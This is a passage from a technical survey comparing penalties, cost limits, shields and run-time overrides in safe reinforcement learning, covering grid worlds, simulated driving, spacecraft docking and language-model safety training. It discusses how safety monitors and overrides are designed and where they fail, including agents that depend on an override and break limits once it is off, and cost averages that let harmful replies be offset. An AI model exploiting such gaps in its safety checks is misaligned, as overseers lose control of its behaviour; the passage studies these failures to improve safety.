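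The two shielded pairs had almost the same policy safety but behaved very differently, because each shield measured safety by its own rules. A high value is therefore informative only if we know the program that defines it, and researchers can't use policy safety to compare agents with different shields.

In another experiment, five players chose whether to contribute to a common fund, and the researchers used shields to make only some of them always contribute. When the players shared neural networks, the unshielded players became more cooperative too, because updates from the shielded players changed the shared parameters. This happened even when the group got back only half a point for each point contributed, so that cooperation left everyone with fewer points.

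## Penalties, cost limits and shields tested on the same tasks

An experiment comparing shields with penalties has to count actual violations rather than rely on policy safety. Even then, the result depends on what each agent knows at the start, how carefully the researchers tune it, and when they count violations.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose an experimenter gives one two-route vehicle a shield that blocks the short route, and trains another with penalties of 50, 100 and 150 points per crash. All three penalties are below the threshold of 200, so the penalised vehicle always ends up on the short route, and penalties seem useless. With a penalty of 300, both vehicles end up on the long route and perform the same in a test after training. But the penalised vehicle needs about 36 crashes to learn reliably that the long route is better, while the shielded vehicle never crashes,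 because its designer already knew that the short route was dangerous. The penalised vehicle started without that information.

A fair comparison therefore gives every agent the same knowledge, tries a wide range of settings for each method, and counts violations both during and after training. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of safe learning algorithms, shows why violations during training should be counted. P3O, which uses an exact penalty, learned faster than two Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks. But during training, it exceeded the cost limit by more than any other constrained method on seven of the eight.

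### Shielding whole manoeuvres

A shield that looks one step ahead may let a car enter a street that is blocked further along. Ascari and colleagues' Probabilistic Option Shielding (POS) applies the reweighting of a probabilistic logic shield to whole manoeuvres, called options, such as driving to the next intersection. The agent completes each manoeuvre before picking another.

A manoeuvre is safe if every step in it is safe. The logic program gives the probability that each step is safe, and the method multiplies these probabilities and averages over the ways the manoeuvre could unfold. If three steps have safety 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the manoeuvre has safety 0.72. A one-step shield would check only the first step and give a safety of 1.

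Calculating the average directly would require a model of how the environment changes. POS instead trains an estimator, called a critic, from experience. After each step, the critic moves its estimate for the agent's position towards

safety of this step × estimated safety of the rest of the manoeuvre

The second factor is 1 if the manoeuvre has just ended. In the example, the critic first learns 0.8 for the last step, then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the last two, and finally 1 × 0.72 = 0.72 for all three. The estimate at the previous intersection, where the agent can still choose another street, therefore reflects the danger ahead.

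Ascari and colleagues prove that if every manoeuvre ends within N steps, N rounds of the exact calculation give the correct answer from any starting estimate. The answer doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses each manoeuvre, so a designer can train the critic in advance or while the agent learns its task. However, the estimate covers only the current manoeuvre, so an intersection can seem safe to enter even if every street leading out of it is dangerous.

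### Two city maps and seven agents

The experiments use LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise, and breaking a safety rule ends the episode. Half of the episodes take place during school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route. The agent observes its coordinates and whether it is school time.

The large map has 43 by 43 cells and includes a military zone that the agent must never enter. Agents that solve this map need about 100 steps, judging by their discounted returns. The stochastic map has 23 by 23 cells and no military zone, but the agent has inertia: with probability 0.3, it repeats its previous move instead of the one it just chose.

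Ascari and colleagues trained two versions of POS, one with a pretrained critic and one whose critic learned online, during training on the task. They compared these with five other agents, all based on PPO:

- two that chose single moves, one without a shield and one with a one-step probabilistic logic shield (PLS)
- three that chose the same manoeuvres as POS, one with no safety measure, one with a fixed penalty per violation, and one with a Lagrangian multiplier

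Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the researchers repeated every run ten times.

Because a violation ends the episode, the agent also loses its chance to earn the point for reaching the goal. On the large map, where every move works as intended, this is enough to make the best policy completely safe without any penalty. Adding a penalty can affect how the agent learns, but it can't make that policy any safer.

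### Every penalty failed on the large map

The researchers first tuned the penalty and the multiplier. They tried six penalties with five runs each, and 16 combinations of cost limit and multiplier step size with three runs each. The table gives the return at the end of training and the total number of violations in these tuning runs.

| Setting | Large map: return / violations | Stochastic map: return / violations |
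|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.1 | 0 / 140 | 0.72 / 112 |
| Penalty of 0.25 | 0 / 144 | 0.69 / 111 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 0 / 147 | 0.68 / 110 |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 0 / 139 | 0.70 / 104 |
| Penalty of 0.9 | 0 / 147 | 0.70 / 94 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0 / 145 | 0.68 / 99 |
| Multiplier, chosen setting | 0.60 / 773 | 0.72 / 77 |

On the large map, no penalised agent learned to reach the goal, although the same agent without a penalty did. The penalised agent probably runs into pedestrians and the military zone long before it first finds the goal, so it learns to stay in the safe streets near the start and never discovers the reward for reaching the goal. Even the smallest penalty, 0.1, had this effect, so any useful value must be between 0 and 0.1, a range the researchers did not try.

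A quickly rising multiplier caused the same problem. With a cost limit of zero and the largest step size, the Lagrangian agent had only 206 violations but never reached the goal. Ascari and colleagues therefore chose the setting with the fewest violations among those that solved the task.

These counts favour agents that fail, and an agent that never moved would have no violations. An agent that wanders around safe streets uses up to 800 steps per episode, so 500,000 steps may contain only about 600 episodes. One that reaches the goal in 100 steps starts about 5,000 episodes and has many more opportunities to break a rule.

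In the final runs on the large map, the online version of POS solved the task with 83% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent and 87% fewer than the agent with no safety measure. These percentages imply that the Lagrange multiplier alone cut violations by only about a quarter. If the Lagrangian agent did about as well as it had in tuning, online POS had roughly 130 violations, about as many as the penalised agents that never reached the goal. The pretrained version of POS had almost none.

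One-step PLS also had few violations on this map and never reached the goal. But PPO without a shield also failed to reach it when choosing single moves, so the shield probably didn't cause the failure. An agent that chooses one cell at a time is unlikely to find a goal 100 moves away by chance, while one that drives from intersection to intersection needs far fewer choices.

### On the stochastic map, every method worked

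All the agents came close to the best possible return on the stochastic map, which makes their violations easier to compare. Online POS had 80% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent, 79% fewer than the penalised agent and 75% fewer than one-step PLS. The pretrained version had 98% or 99% fewer than each of those three.

These figures also imply that one-step PLS had only about a fifth fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent, despite having correct rules and perfect sensors. Its rules check the cell that the chosen move leads to, but inertia may carry the agent into a different cell. For example, an agent beside a pedestrian can choose to turn left, which the program rates as completely safe, and still drive straight into the pedestrian. The POS critic learned from the agent's actual movements. Part of the gap comes from the rules leaving out inertia, which a designer who knew about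 it could have added to the one-step program.

### What the shielded agents knew in advance

The shielded agents had much more information than the others. Their program contained the safety rules, and error-free sensors detected whether each neighbouring cell held a pedestrian or belonged to the military zone. The penalised and Lagrangian agents had only their coordinates and the school-time signal, and they received a penalty or cost only after breaking a rule. A fairer test would give all the agents the same sensors.

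The perfect sensors also gave every step a safety of exactly 0 or 1, so the experiment doesn't test how POS handles uncertain readings.

The near-zero violation totals for the pretrained critic need particular caution because they may be incomplete. Ascari and colleagues count the violations in the 500,000-step run and do not mention the data used for pretraining. If the agent collected that data by driving into forbidden cells, the totals omit those violations, which would matter on a real street though not in a simulator. The online figures are therefore better for comparison with the other methods.

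*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a hard override with a penalty when both rely on the same knowledge, a safety test that looks one step ahead. Its agents choose how long a controller can wait before its next update, and longer waits save communication. One agent had an override that replaced any choice that failed the test. Another had no override but lost points for failing, with a multiplier that adjusted the size of the deduction.

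The agent with the override had no violations. The Lagrangian agent had a violation rate of up to 35.4% on a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone), even when the researchers used its best saved version. Its average wait was also 21% to 52% shorter than the override agent's across three tasks. At the end of training on a pendulum task, its violation rate was 43% with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, so some runs must have been fairly safe and others almost entirely unsafe. Since both agents used the same test, the difference came from what happened after an action failed it. However, the Lagrangian agent's penalty had an adjustable multiplier, so the experiment doesn't show how a well-chosen fixed penalty would have done.

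### Adding a shield to a penalised agent

In the MiniGridSafe experiments, Pranger and Könighofer kept the penalty for every agent and also gave some agents a shield. On the slippery path beside lava, the agent could slip north or south with probability 0.1, depending on the slope of the tile. The researchers tested shields that allowed actions with a risk of at most 1% or 0.1%. Both shields kept the agent away from the lava, and the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training. The shielded agents still fell in a few times, which the thresholds allow.

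In a second task, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 if the opponent caught it and 0.01 for every step. This time the shield allowed no risk. The researchers computed the shield by treating the task as a game in which the opponent always makes the most dangerous move, although the opponent in the task followed a fixed route.

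The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and the opponent caught it throughout training. Being caught reduced the agent's reward no more than 100 steps of wandering did, so a larger penalty might have encouraged it to avoid the opponent, but the researchers tried only one value. They averaged five runs for each agent. The shield's model matched the environment exactly.

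### Rules that need memory

The lava and the opponent are dangers that an agent can detect from the current state. Goodall and Belardinelli also tested rules about sequences of events. Under one rule, an agent that enters zone B must reach zone M and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps. A 22-state automaton tracks this rule.

The backup policy in their method, RECREG, takes over whenever the estimated risk of the next action exceeds a limit for that step. The estimate assumes that the backup policy chooses every action after that one. The limits for all steps add up to the total risk the designer allows, so a series of individually acceptable actions cannot exceed that total if the estimates are accurate.

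Splitting a total risk of 2.5% equally over 250 steps would be very strict, because it would allow only 0.01% per step. RECREG therefore subtracts only the immediate risk of each action from the total and carries the rest forward.

One of the comparison agents received a fixed penalty of 10 points per violation, or 100 in the buffer task. It had access to the same automaton, so it could track whether it had entered zone B. The next table shows this agent, PPO with a multiplier, and the version of RECREG that learns without a model. Each entry gives the return, then the share of episodes in which the agent obeyed the rule, averaged over the last 100 episodes of ten runs.

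| Task | Required safety | Fixed penalty | PPO with multiplier | RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a data buffer from emptying | 96% | −22.3 / 97.5% | −25.0 / 99.0% | −21.7 / 96.1% |
| Cross a bridge, avoid lava | 95% | 1.00 / 99.8% | 0.00 / 95.9% | 1.00 / 99.8% |
| Small grid, avoid B | 95% | 1.00 / 99.8% | 1.00 / 97.4% | 0.91 / 99.6% |
| Small grid, stay in B one extra step (memory) | 95% | 1.00 / 99.6% | 1.00 / 94.5% | 0.94 / 99.6% |
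| Second bridge, avoid lava | 99% | 0.41 / 98.5% | 0.69 / 97.9% | 0.67 / 99.5% |
| Large grid, avoid B | 99% | 20.5 / 87.7% | 21.4 / 93.8% | 21.4 / 98.0% |
| Large grid, stay in B one extra step (memory) | 99% | 22.7 / 94.9% | 22.7 / 94.2% | 22.0 / 97.8% |
| Large grid, reach M after B (memory) | 99% | 22.4 / 94.7% | 19.1 / 96.8% | 26.5 / 97.9% |
| Small Pacman maze, avoid the ghost | 99% | 0.93 / 88.3% | 0.98 / 89.1% | 0.91 / 89.4% |

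On the four tasks that required 95% or 96% safety, the agent trained with a fixed penalty met the requirement every time and earned at least as much reward as RECREG on three. On the five stricter tasks it was less safe than RECREG, but the difference was clear only on the large grid. The penalised agent did worst on a large-grid rule that requires no memory, so memory doesn't explain the gap.

On the last large-grid task, RECREG's policy was safer and earned more reward than the penalised agent's. If we ignore discounting, RECREG's policy would score higher under a penalty of any size, so the penalised agent failed to find the best policy for its own reward. Changing K might not have fixed this.

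RECREG missed the 99% requirement on the large grid too. The results tables list the requirement for these tasks as 99%, but the published settings list it as 97.5%, which RECREG did meet. The figures also cover only the end of training. The version without a model has to learn what is dangerous from violations, so it isn't safe from the start.

The penalised agent was also more sensitive to small changes. Goodall and Belardinelli gave both agents extra cost signals that discouraged them from moving closer to a violation in the automaton. One version of these signals led the penalised agent to a very safe policy that earned no reward, while RECREG became only somewhat less stable and ended with a worse policy. Another version helped both agents.

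In the Pacman maze, knowledge of the transition probabilities made a larger difference than the choice between a penalty and a shield. When RECREG had the true probabilities, it avoided the ghost in 99.7% of episodes and earned a reward of 0.995. Without them, it avoided the ghost in 89.4% of episodes, barely more than the penalised agent's 88.3%. A version that estimated the probabilities from data reached 98.4% but earned a reward of only 0.06.

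Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the fully informed version with the shield that gives the agent a risk budget to divide among possible next states. RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks. They attribute this to the many extra choices that dividing a budget requires. However, the two methods used different learning algorithms, which may explain part of the difference.

### From small grids to images

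For tasks with camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains inside that model. In the arcade game Seaquest, a submarine that had picked up a diver had to surface within 30 steps. RECREG scored 2,700 points with 2.5 violations per 10,000 steps. A Lagrangian version of DreamerV3 had slightly fewer violations, 1.9, but scored only 580. With no constraint, DreamerV3 scored 2,440 with 17.9 violations, so in this game the shield improved safety without reducing the score.

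The results were different on three Safety Gym tasks with simple rules about avoiding obstacles. Each entry gives the return, then the violation rate.

| Task | No constraint | Multiplier | RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 22.2 / 5.6% | 19.1 / 1.1% | 17.3 / 0.5% |
| Point robot, more obstacles | 20.6 / 18.8% | 12.7 / 3.4% | 7.9 / 2.1% |
| Car, reach goals | 17.4 / 8.4% | 11.2 / 4.4% | 7.6 / 0.4% |

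RECREG was safer on every task but earned less reward. These figures can't show which method is better, because a stricter cost limit might have given the Lagrangian agent the same safety and reward. To find out, the researchers would have to train both methods at several levels of strictness and compare their returns at equal violation rates.

### A penalty for needing the shield

An older benchmark tested whether a penalty and a shield can work together. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor in place despite random disturbances. They used five combinations of learning algorithm and action type, with ten runs each. All the shields used the same precomputed set of safe states, which makes this one of the better-controlled comparisons of shields.

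The benchmark covered the three kinds of intervention that Alechina and Logan list: replacing an unsafe action (here with a random safe one), moving it to the nearest safe one, and offering only safe actions. All three prevented every violation. Replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least often. Moving an action to the nearest safe one sometimes failed because small numerical errors left the optimization program without a solution. It also tended to leave the agent at the edge of the safe region, with few safe actions at the next step.

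The researchers then varied what the agent learned from an intervention. Subtracting a constant from the reward whenever the shield intervened gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. With this penalty, the shielded agents earned more reward than the average unshielded agent. Alshiekh and colleagues had suggested penalising rejected actions, and this benchmark supports the idea across several algorithms.

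Such a penalty also helps with the problem of rare accidents, because an untrained agent often proposes dangerous actions and so gets many examples to learn from. But the benchmark doesn't compare a shield with a penalty for violations. The unshielded agents' rewards depended on how well they balanced or held position, with no separate deduction for leaving the safe states.

### Findings that recur

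Shields based on accurate information reduced violations during training in every study here that counted them. Unshielded agents often kept breaking rules after their rewards had levelled off, both beside the lava in MiniGridSafe and in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark. Protection comes later when the shield has to learn its model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports violations early in training, while the learned model was still inaccurate, and perfect safety once the model had improved. The policy trained with that shield was still unsafe without it at the end of training.

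The effect on reward varies much more. In LogiCity and MiniGridSafe, shielded agents learned their tasks quickly. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) reports a similar benefit in robot control. Its method changes each action as little as possible while ensuring that a backup policy can still bring the robot to safety. The method was completely safe and outperformed every other method tested at keeping a vehicle in its lane and flying a quadrotor through a loop, but it needs the exact equations of motion. In Safety Gym, shielded agents were safer but earned much less reward.

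Results for penalties depend heavily on the task and the values tried. Six penalties failed completely on one LogiCity map and worked on the other, and a single fixed penalty matched a shield on the easier RECREG tasks. No experiment has yet penalized every action that the shield's own program classifies as unsafe, using penalties from very small to very large, and compared the results with the shield's. The experiment in *Learning When to Act* comes closest, and there the hard override clearly did better.

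## Use in driving, spacecraft docking and language-model training

Most of the experiments so far used games, grids and benchmark robots, where a violation harms nobody. Researchers have also tried penalties, cost limits and shields in driving, spaceflight and the training of language models. In driving and spaceflight, a violation is a physical event that a program can detect, such as a collision or excessive speed, but with language models someone first has to decide what counts as a harmful reply.

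### A left turn without traffic lights

In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated car to turn left at a junction without traffic lights. Another car and a pedestrian, both somewhat unpredictable, may cross its path. At each step, the car being trained brakes hard or moderately, holds its speed or accelerates.

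The specification is the formula

¬collision U goal

with a minimum probability of 0.9999. The shielded agent has a probabilistic shield, which allows only actions that can still meet this minimum, or the safest action if none can. The penalised agent can take any action. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 to 5 points for a collision and up to 0.05 points per action, depending on the setting.

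The researchers also tested a handwritten driving program and an agent that picks permitted actions at random. Each entry gives the collision rate over 10,000 simulated runs, then the average number of steps to cross.

| Driver | Pedestrian only | Car only | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random permitted actions | 0% / 77 | 0% / 76 | 0% / 87 |
| Handwritten program | 0.05% / 42 | 2.18% / 27 | 3.62% / 42 |
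| Penalised agent | 0.63% / 23 | 0.20% / 15 | 0.96% / 22 |
| Shielded agent | 0% / 17 | 0% / 22 | 0% / 28 |

With only a pedestrian to avoid, the shielded agent was safer and faster than the penalised one. When another car was present, the shielded agent took 28% to 52% longer to cross.

With a penalty of 5 points, the penalised car never left its starting position. It probably failed to learn, because waiting was not the best policy. Ignoring discounting and action penalties, crossing has a higher expected reward than waiting if the car collides on fewer than one attempt in six. At the 0.96% collision rate in the table, crossing would earn about 0.94 points on average, compared with 0 for waiting. But an untrained car may well collide on more than one attempt in six, and so learn to wait before it learns to cross safely. The penalised agents on the large LogiCity map may have failed for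 a similar reason.

A penalty of 5 may also be too small to make caution worthwhile. At the highest action cost, the shielded agent's six extra steps reduce its reward by about 0.32 points. Avoiding a 0.96% collision risk is worth that loss only if the penalty exceeds about 33 points, which is several times larger than the penalty that already stopped the car from moving. Training with a penalty that grows as the car improves might solve this, but the study didn't try it.

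The shielded agent also had more information, because its shield came from a model of how the other car and the pedestrian move. The penalised agent had to learn this from collisions.

Zero collisions in 10,000 runs isn't enough to confirm the 0.9999 requirement. A car with a true collision rate of 0.03%, three times the permitted rate, would still have a 5% chance of passing the test. The guarantee is also weaker than Bouton and colleagues state, because the shield checks each action separately and small permitted risks can add up, as in Heck and colleagues' three-step example. Over the 22 steps of an average crossing with one other car, the total could in principle reach about 0.2%.

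### Traffic rules as formulas

Bouton and colleagues suggest temporal logic as a way for regulators to state requirements precisely. Many traffic rules have a simple logical form:

- Stop sign: ¬enter W stopped ("do not enter the junction until you have stopped")
- Pedestrian crossing: G(pedestrian on crossing → ¬enter crossing)
- Following distance: G(gap > safe gap)

The third rule needs more work. If another driver cuts in, the gap becomes too small through no fault of the car behind, so the designer has to add an exception, such as allowing three seconds to restore the gap. This requires a logic that can express time windows. The designer also has to define "safe gap" outside the logic, taking account of speed and braking distance.

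The formula in the intersection study covers much less than the traffic code. A car that forces others to brake hard still satisfies the formula, as long as nobody collides. The formula's operator U requires the car to reach its goal eventually, but the shield doesn't enforce this. It permits waiting at every step because the car could still cross later. The random driver therefore took about 80 steps to cross without breaking any rule that the shield checks.

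### Hard rules outside the learned policy

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommended a design that separates choosing a goal from choosing a path. If the learned policy selects merging ahead of a van, for example, conventional software generates possible trajectories, discards any that would break a hard rule, and picks the remaining one that best fits the goal. If none remains, the car falls back on a safe manoeuvre such as braking.

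Engineers can test and correct the rules without retraining the policy. The reward also no longer needs a very large penalty for rare accidents. But the planner may reject many of the policy's goals and leave the car hesitating in traffic.

Splitting control between a learned policy and a planner doesn't by itself protect against collisions. In *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), the policy chooses a target speed and position, and the planner turns them into a path. The planner's equations only make the path smooth, so avoiding collisions depends on what the policy has learned.

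### Cost limits in simulated traffic

Li and Okhrin's policy learns from a cost that combines the probability of a collision with its severity. Probabilistic logic shields do not account for severity. The severity for each road user depends on the speeds and masses involved. When a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian, the formula assigns 95% of the relative speed to the pedestrian and 5% to the car. The cost also rises when risk is unevenly distributed among road users.

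The researchers trained their agents on 1,300 scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles in US cities and replayed in a simulator, then tested them on 75 new scenes. They subtracted the cost from one agent's reward, and for others they set a cost limit enforced with a multiplier. The table gives the average risk to other road users.

| Agent | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
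| Risk cost as a penalty | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Cost limit | 0.165 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| Cost limit with replay of risky moments | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |

The cost limit alone did about as well as the penalty. Performance clearly improved when the algorithm used replay to train more often on moments where it had predicted reward or cost poorly. This version of replay tracks the two kinds of prediction error separately, so it needs a cost that is separate from the reward. That is a practical advantage of a cost limit, although a designer could also replay high-penalty moments for a penalised agent.

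The test measures risk with the same formulas as the agents' training cost, so it would miss any danger the formulas leave out. The training cost also uses the recorded future paths of pedestrians and cyclists, with some noise added, and a car learning on a real road would not have those recordings.

Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, counted collisions instead. Their simulated car had to turn left, turn right or go straight at a junction with up to ten other vehicles. Most of the agents used soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning algorithm with an entropy bonus. Every agent earned 100 points for arriving and lost 50 for a collision. This penalty is a fairly weak deterrent, because on those two terms alone the expected reward for crossing is positive as long as the car collides on fewer than two thirds of its attempts.

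Some agents also lost points for coming within half a metre of another vehicle, and others had a cost limit. The researchers' own method uses a cost limit and replaces the standard network with an attention network, which learns which nearby vehicles matter most. If a learned estimate of an action's risk is too high, the program also adjusts the action in up to 50 small steps until the estimate is acceptable.

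| Agent | Collisions, left turn | Collisions, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 38.4% | 25.9% |
| PPO with near-miss penalty | 31.4% | 20.9% |
| SAC with near-miss penalty | 17.6% | 13.7% |
| SAC with multiplier | 17.4% | 12.6% |
| SAC with multiplier and action correction | 13.2% | 7.6% |
| SAC with attention network only | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| Full method | 2.8% | 1.6% |

The penalty for near misses and the multiplier again gave similar results. Correcting the car's actions helped, but the attention network helped more. With that network and only the ordinary collision penalty, the car collided less often than it did with a standard network and any of the safety methods. Much of the collision risk at this junction apparently arose because the standard network processed information about the traffic poorly, and a better constraint can't fix that.

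Leng and colleagues also report that, under the full method, only 0.5% of crossings ended with the car having neither collided nor arrived within 25 seconds, so the method didn't achieve its safety by waiting. But the car still collided on about one crossing in sixty, and the action correction does not guarantee safety because it relies on a learned estimate of risk. None of these three driving studies tested its agent in a real car.

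### Run-time assurance

In aerospace, a run-time assurance system checks a controller's commands and overrides the unsafe ones, much as a post-shield does. The controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, as long as engineers have thoroughly checked the monitor and the backup controller.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes the main design choices for checking and correcting a spacecraft's commands. An explicit monitor tests the spacecraft's state against a formula, such as a speed limit. An implicit monitor simulates the path ahead to check whether the spacecraft would stay within its constraints. When a command fails the test, a switching system hands control to a backup controller, while a filtering system changes the command as little as possible. Filters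 can handle many constraints at once but need access to low-level commands such as thrust.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested these designs on simulated docking. A small spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and must come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The override limits its speed to 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for each metre from the target, or about 0.41 at 100 metres.

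This limit still allows 0.24 metres per second at 20 metres. Arriving at that speed counts as a crash in the simulation, so a spacecraft can obey the safety rule all the way and still crash.

### Whether agents come to depend on the override

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, ten in each of 88 setups, on docking in two and three dimensions and on balancing a pendulum. They tested every agent with the override on and off. The next table gives results for PPO on two-dimensional docking with two switching systems. Each entry shows the share of successful dockings with the override on and with it off, then the average number of steps over the speed limit per episode with it off.

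| Training | Explicit monitor | Implicit monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No override, no penalty | 60% / 47% / 132 | 73% / 27% / 144 |
| No override, penalty per violation | 67% / 68% / 1.1 | 91% / 93% / 1.0 |
| Override, no penalty | 85% / 83% / 155 | 92% / 34% / 148 |
| Override, penalty per intervention | 88% / 89% / 1.2 | 73% / 46% / 148 |
| Override, learning from the corrected action | 0% / 0% / 18 | 2% / 0% / 90 |

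Agents trained with an override sometimes came to depend on it. With the implicit monitor and no penalty, success fell from 92% to 34% when the researchers switched the override off. Hamilton and colleagues treat a large drop in return and success as the sign of dependence, but agents can depend on the override even if they often succeed without it. With the explicit monitor and no penalty, agents docked 83% of the time without the override but exceeded the speed limit on about two thirds of their steps.

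Penalizing each intervention removed this dependence with the explicit switching system. With the other three designs tested in two dimensions, agents still exceeded the limit on about 150 steps per episode once the override was off. The penalty may have been too small. Agents lost 0.001 points per intervention, compared with at least 0.1 points per step over the limit when they had no override. A spacecraft could rely on the override 200 times and lose only 0.2 points, about a tenth of a good score. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of larger penalties to future work.

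Agents trained with PPO almost completely failed to learn to dock when they learned from the corrected action as if they had chosen it. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the agents explored too little. Another possible cause is the mismatch described for rejection-based shields, since PPO assumes that the recorded actions came from its own policy.

The researchers conclude that an ordinary penalty for violations, with no override, was the most effective training method overall, and that a penalty for each intervention by the override is best when training itself must be safe. The first finding is the strongest result for plain penalties among the studies covered here, but it depends on ranking the methods by performance with the override off, and an operator would probably leave it on. The penalised agents also broke the speed limit while learning.

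The success rates are noisy too. The choice of monitor did not affect the agents trained with a penalty and no override, so in tests with the override off, their success rate should have been about the same in all four sets of experiments, but it ranged from 68% to 93%. Their violations were much more consistent, at 1.0 to 1.2 per episode.

*Learning When to Act* found a clearer benefit from training with an override. Without the override and its penalty, the controller's average wait between updates fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 on three tasks, and one measure of the quadrotor's deviation from its target tripled. The experiment removed the override and penalty together, so it can't separate their effects.

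Hamilton and colleagues also tried to replicate earlier comparisons of safe learning methods using the original code. In some comparisons, only the safe agents had easier starting positions or tuned settings, and in others the ordinary agents had to keep learning after a crash they could not recover from. Once the researchers corrected for such differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

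### What has flown in space

Learned controllers have flown in orbit, but in the tests described here they pointed a satellite rather than docking it. According to Hobbs and colleagues, pointing is easier to learn than docking and safer to test, because errors mainly pose a manageable risk to the satellite's power supply and communications.

Lu et al. (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, report a test on InnoCube, a small satellite. A policy trained in simulation pointed it to within 1 degree on each axis in all seven trials, while the satellite's conventional controller did so in three of seven. The test measured pointing accuracy and did not assess whether the policy could obey a safety rule.

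The test Hobbs and colleagues describe did include a safety rule. A learned controller on another small satellite had to aim a sensor at a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. As the Sun approached the target, the controller turned the sensor away from the target to stay within the limit. Later simulations from the same starting conditions closely matched the flight. Before launch, tests on the flight processor had revealed an error in how the software calculated its pointing commands.

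The controller obeyed the Sun rule in this flight, but one flight is not enough to estimate how often it would fail. Hobbs and colleagues left their analysis of the override to a later paper, so the flight provides no evidence about run-time assurance. The docking evidence here comes only from simulation, and Hamilton and colleagues did not test with noisy sensors or on real hardware.

### A separate cost model for harmful replies

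Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply people would prefer. The language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt is the state and the whole reply can be treated as one action.

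When someone asks for dangerous advice, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, so anyone giving the replies a single ranking has to weigh helpfulness against harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore collected separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. People also labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

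A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives harmful replies a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. A score of 0 means a reply is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and a score of 2 means an 88% chance that it is harmful.

Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a harm score of 0 or less, but this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score plus a margin d and used a multiplier to set the weight of harm. Because scores can be negative, harmless replies can offset harmful ones. For example, nine replies scoring −2 and one scoring 10 average −0.8, which meets a limit of 0 even though one reply in ten is almost certainly harmful. A cost that counts harmful replies would not allow this, because it could never be negative.

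Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. Between rounds, people tried to provoke harmful replies, and the researchers added the successful prompts to the training data. Human evaluators judged the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original. The researchers also report that the adjustable multiplier balanced the two aims better than a fixed weight did.

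### Written rules that add up to a reward

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method developed at OpenAI that starts from written rules. The researchers break a policy into propositions that are true or false of a single reply, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses", "is judgmental" and "complies". Rules then combine them. In a simplified example, the ideal reply to a request that the model should refuse satisfies

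refuses ∧ ¬judgmental ∧ ¬complies

Another language model, the grader, reads each reply and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. If it gives 0.9 for "refuses", 0.2 for "judgmental" and 0.05 for "complies", the program multiplies 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 to get 0.68, then rescales this against the scores for worse kinds of reply. This multiplication treats the propositions as independent, as ProbLog does with its facts.

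The result doesn't block the reply or change its probability directly, as a shield would. The program multiplies each probability φ by a weight w and adds the products to the ordinary reward:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The logical statements therefore act as penalties and bonuses. If a judgmental tone has a weight of −2 and the grader assigns a 90% probability that a reply has that tone, the reply loses 1.8 points. If the tone also adds more than 1.8 points for helpfulness, the reply still scores higher overall than it would without it, just as the two-route vehicle takes the short route when the penalty is too small.

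Mu and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting the weights to generated examples. A language model writes an ideal reply and several bad ones for each prompt, and the program adjusts the weights so that the total reward ranks the replies correctly. This replaces guesswork about K with a calculation, but it doesn't guarantee the right ranking for replies unlike the examples.

| | Safe RLHF | Rule-based rewards |
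|---|---|---|
| What people provide | Rankings and safety labels for replies | Written rules and 518 labelled replies for tuning the grader's prompts |
| What judges a new reply | A learned cost model | A language model answering yes-or-no questions |
| Weight of safety during training | Changes with the average cost | Fixed in advance |
| How to change the policy | Collect new labels | Rewrite the rules and refit the weights |

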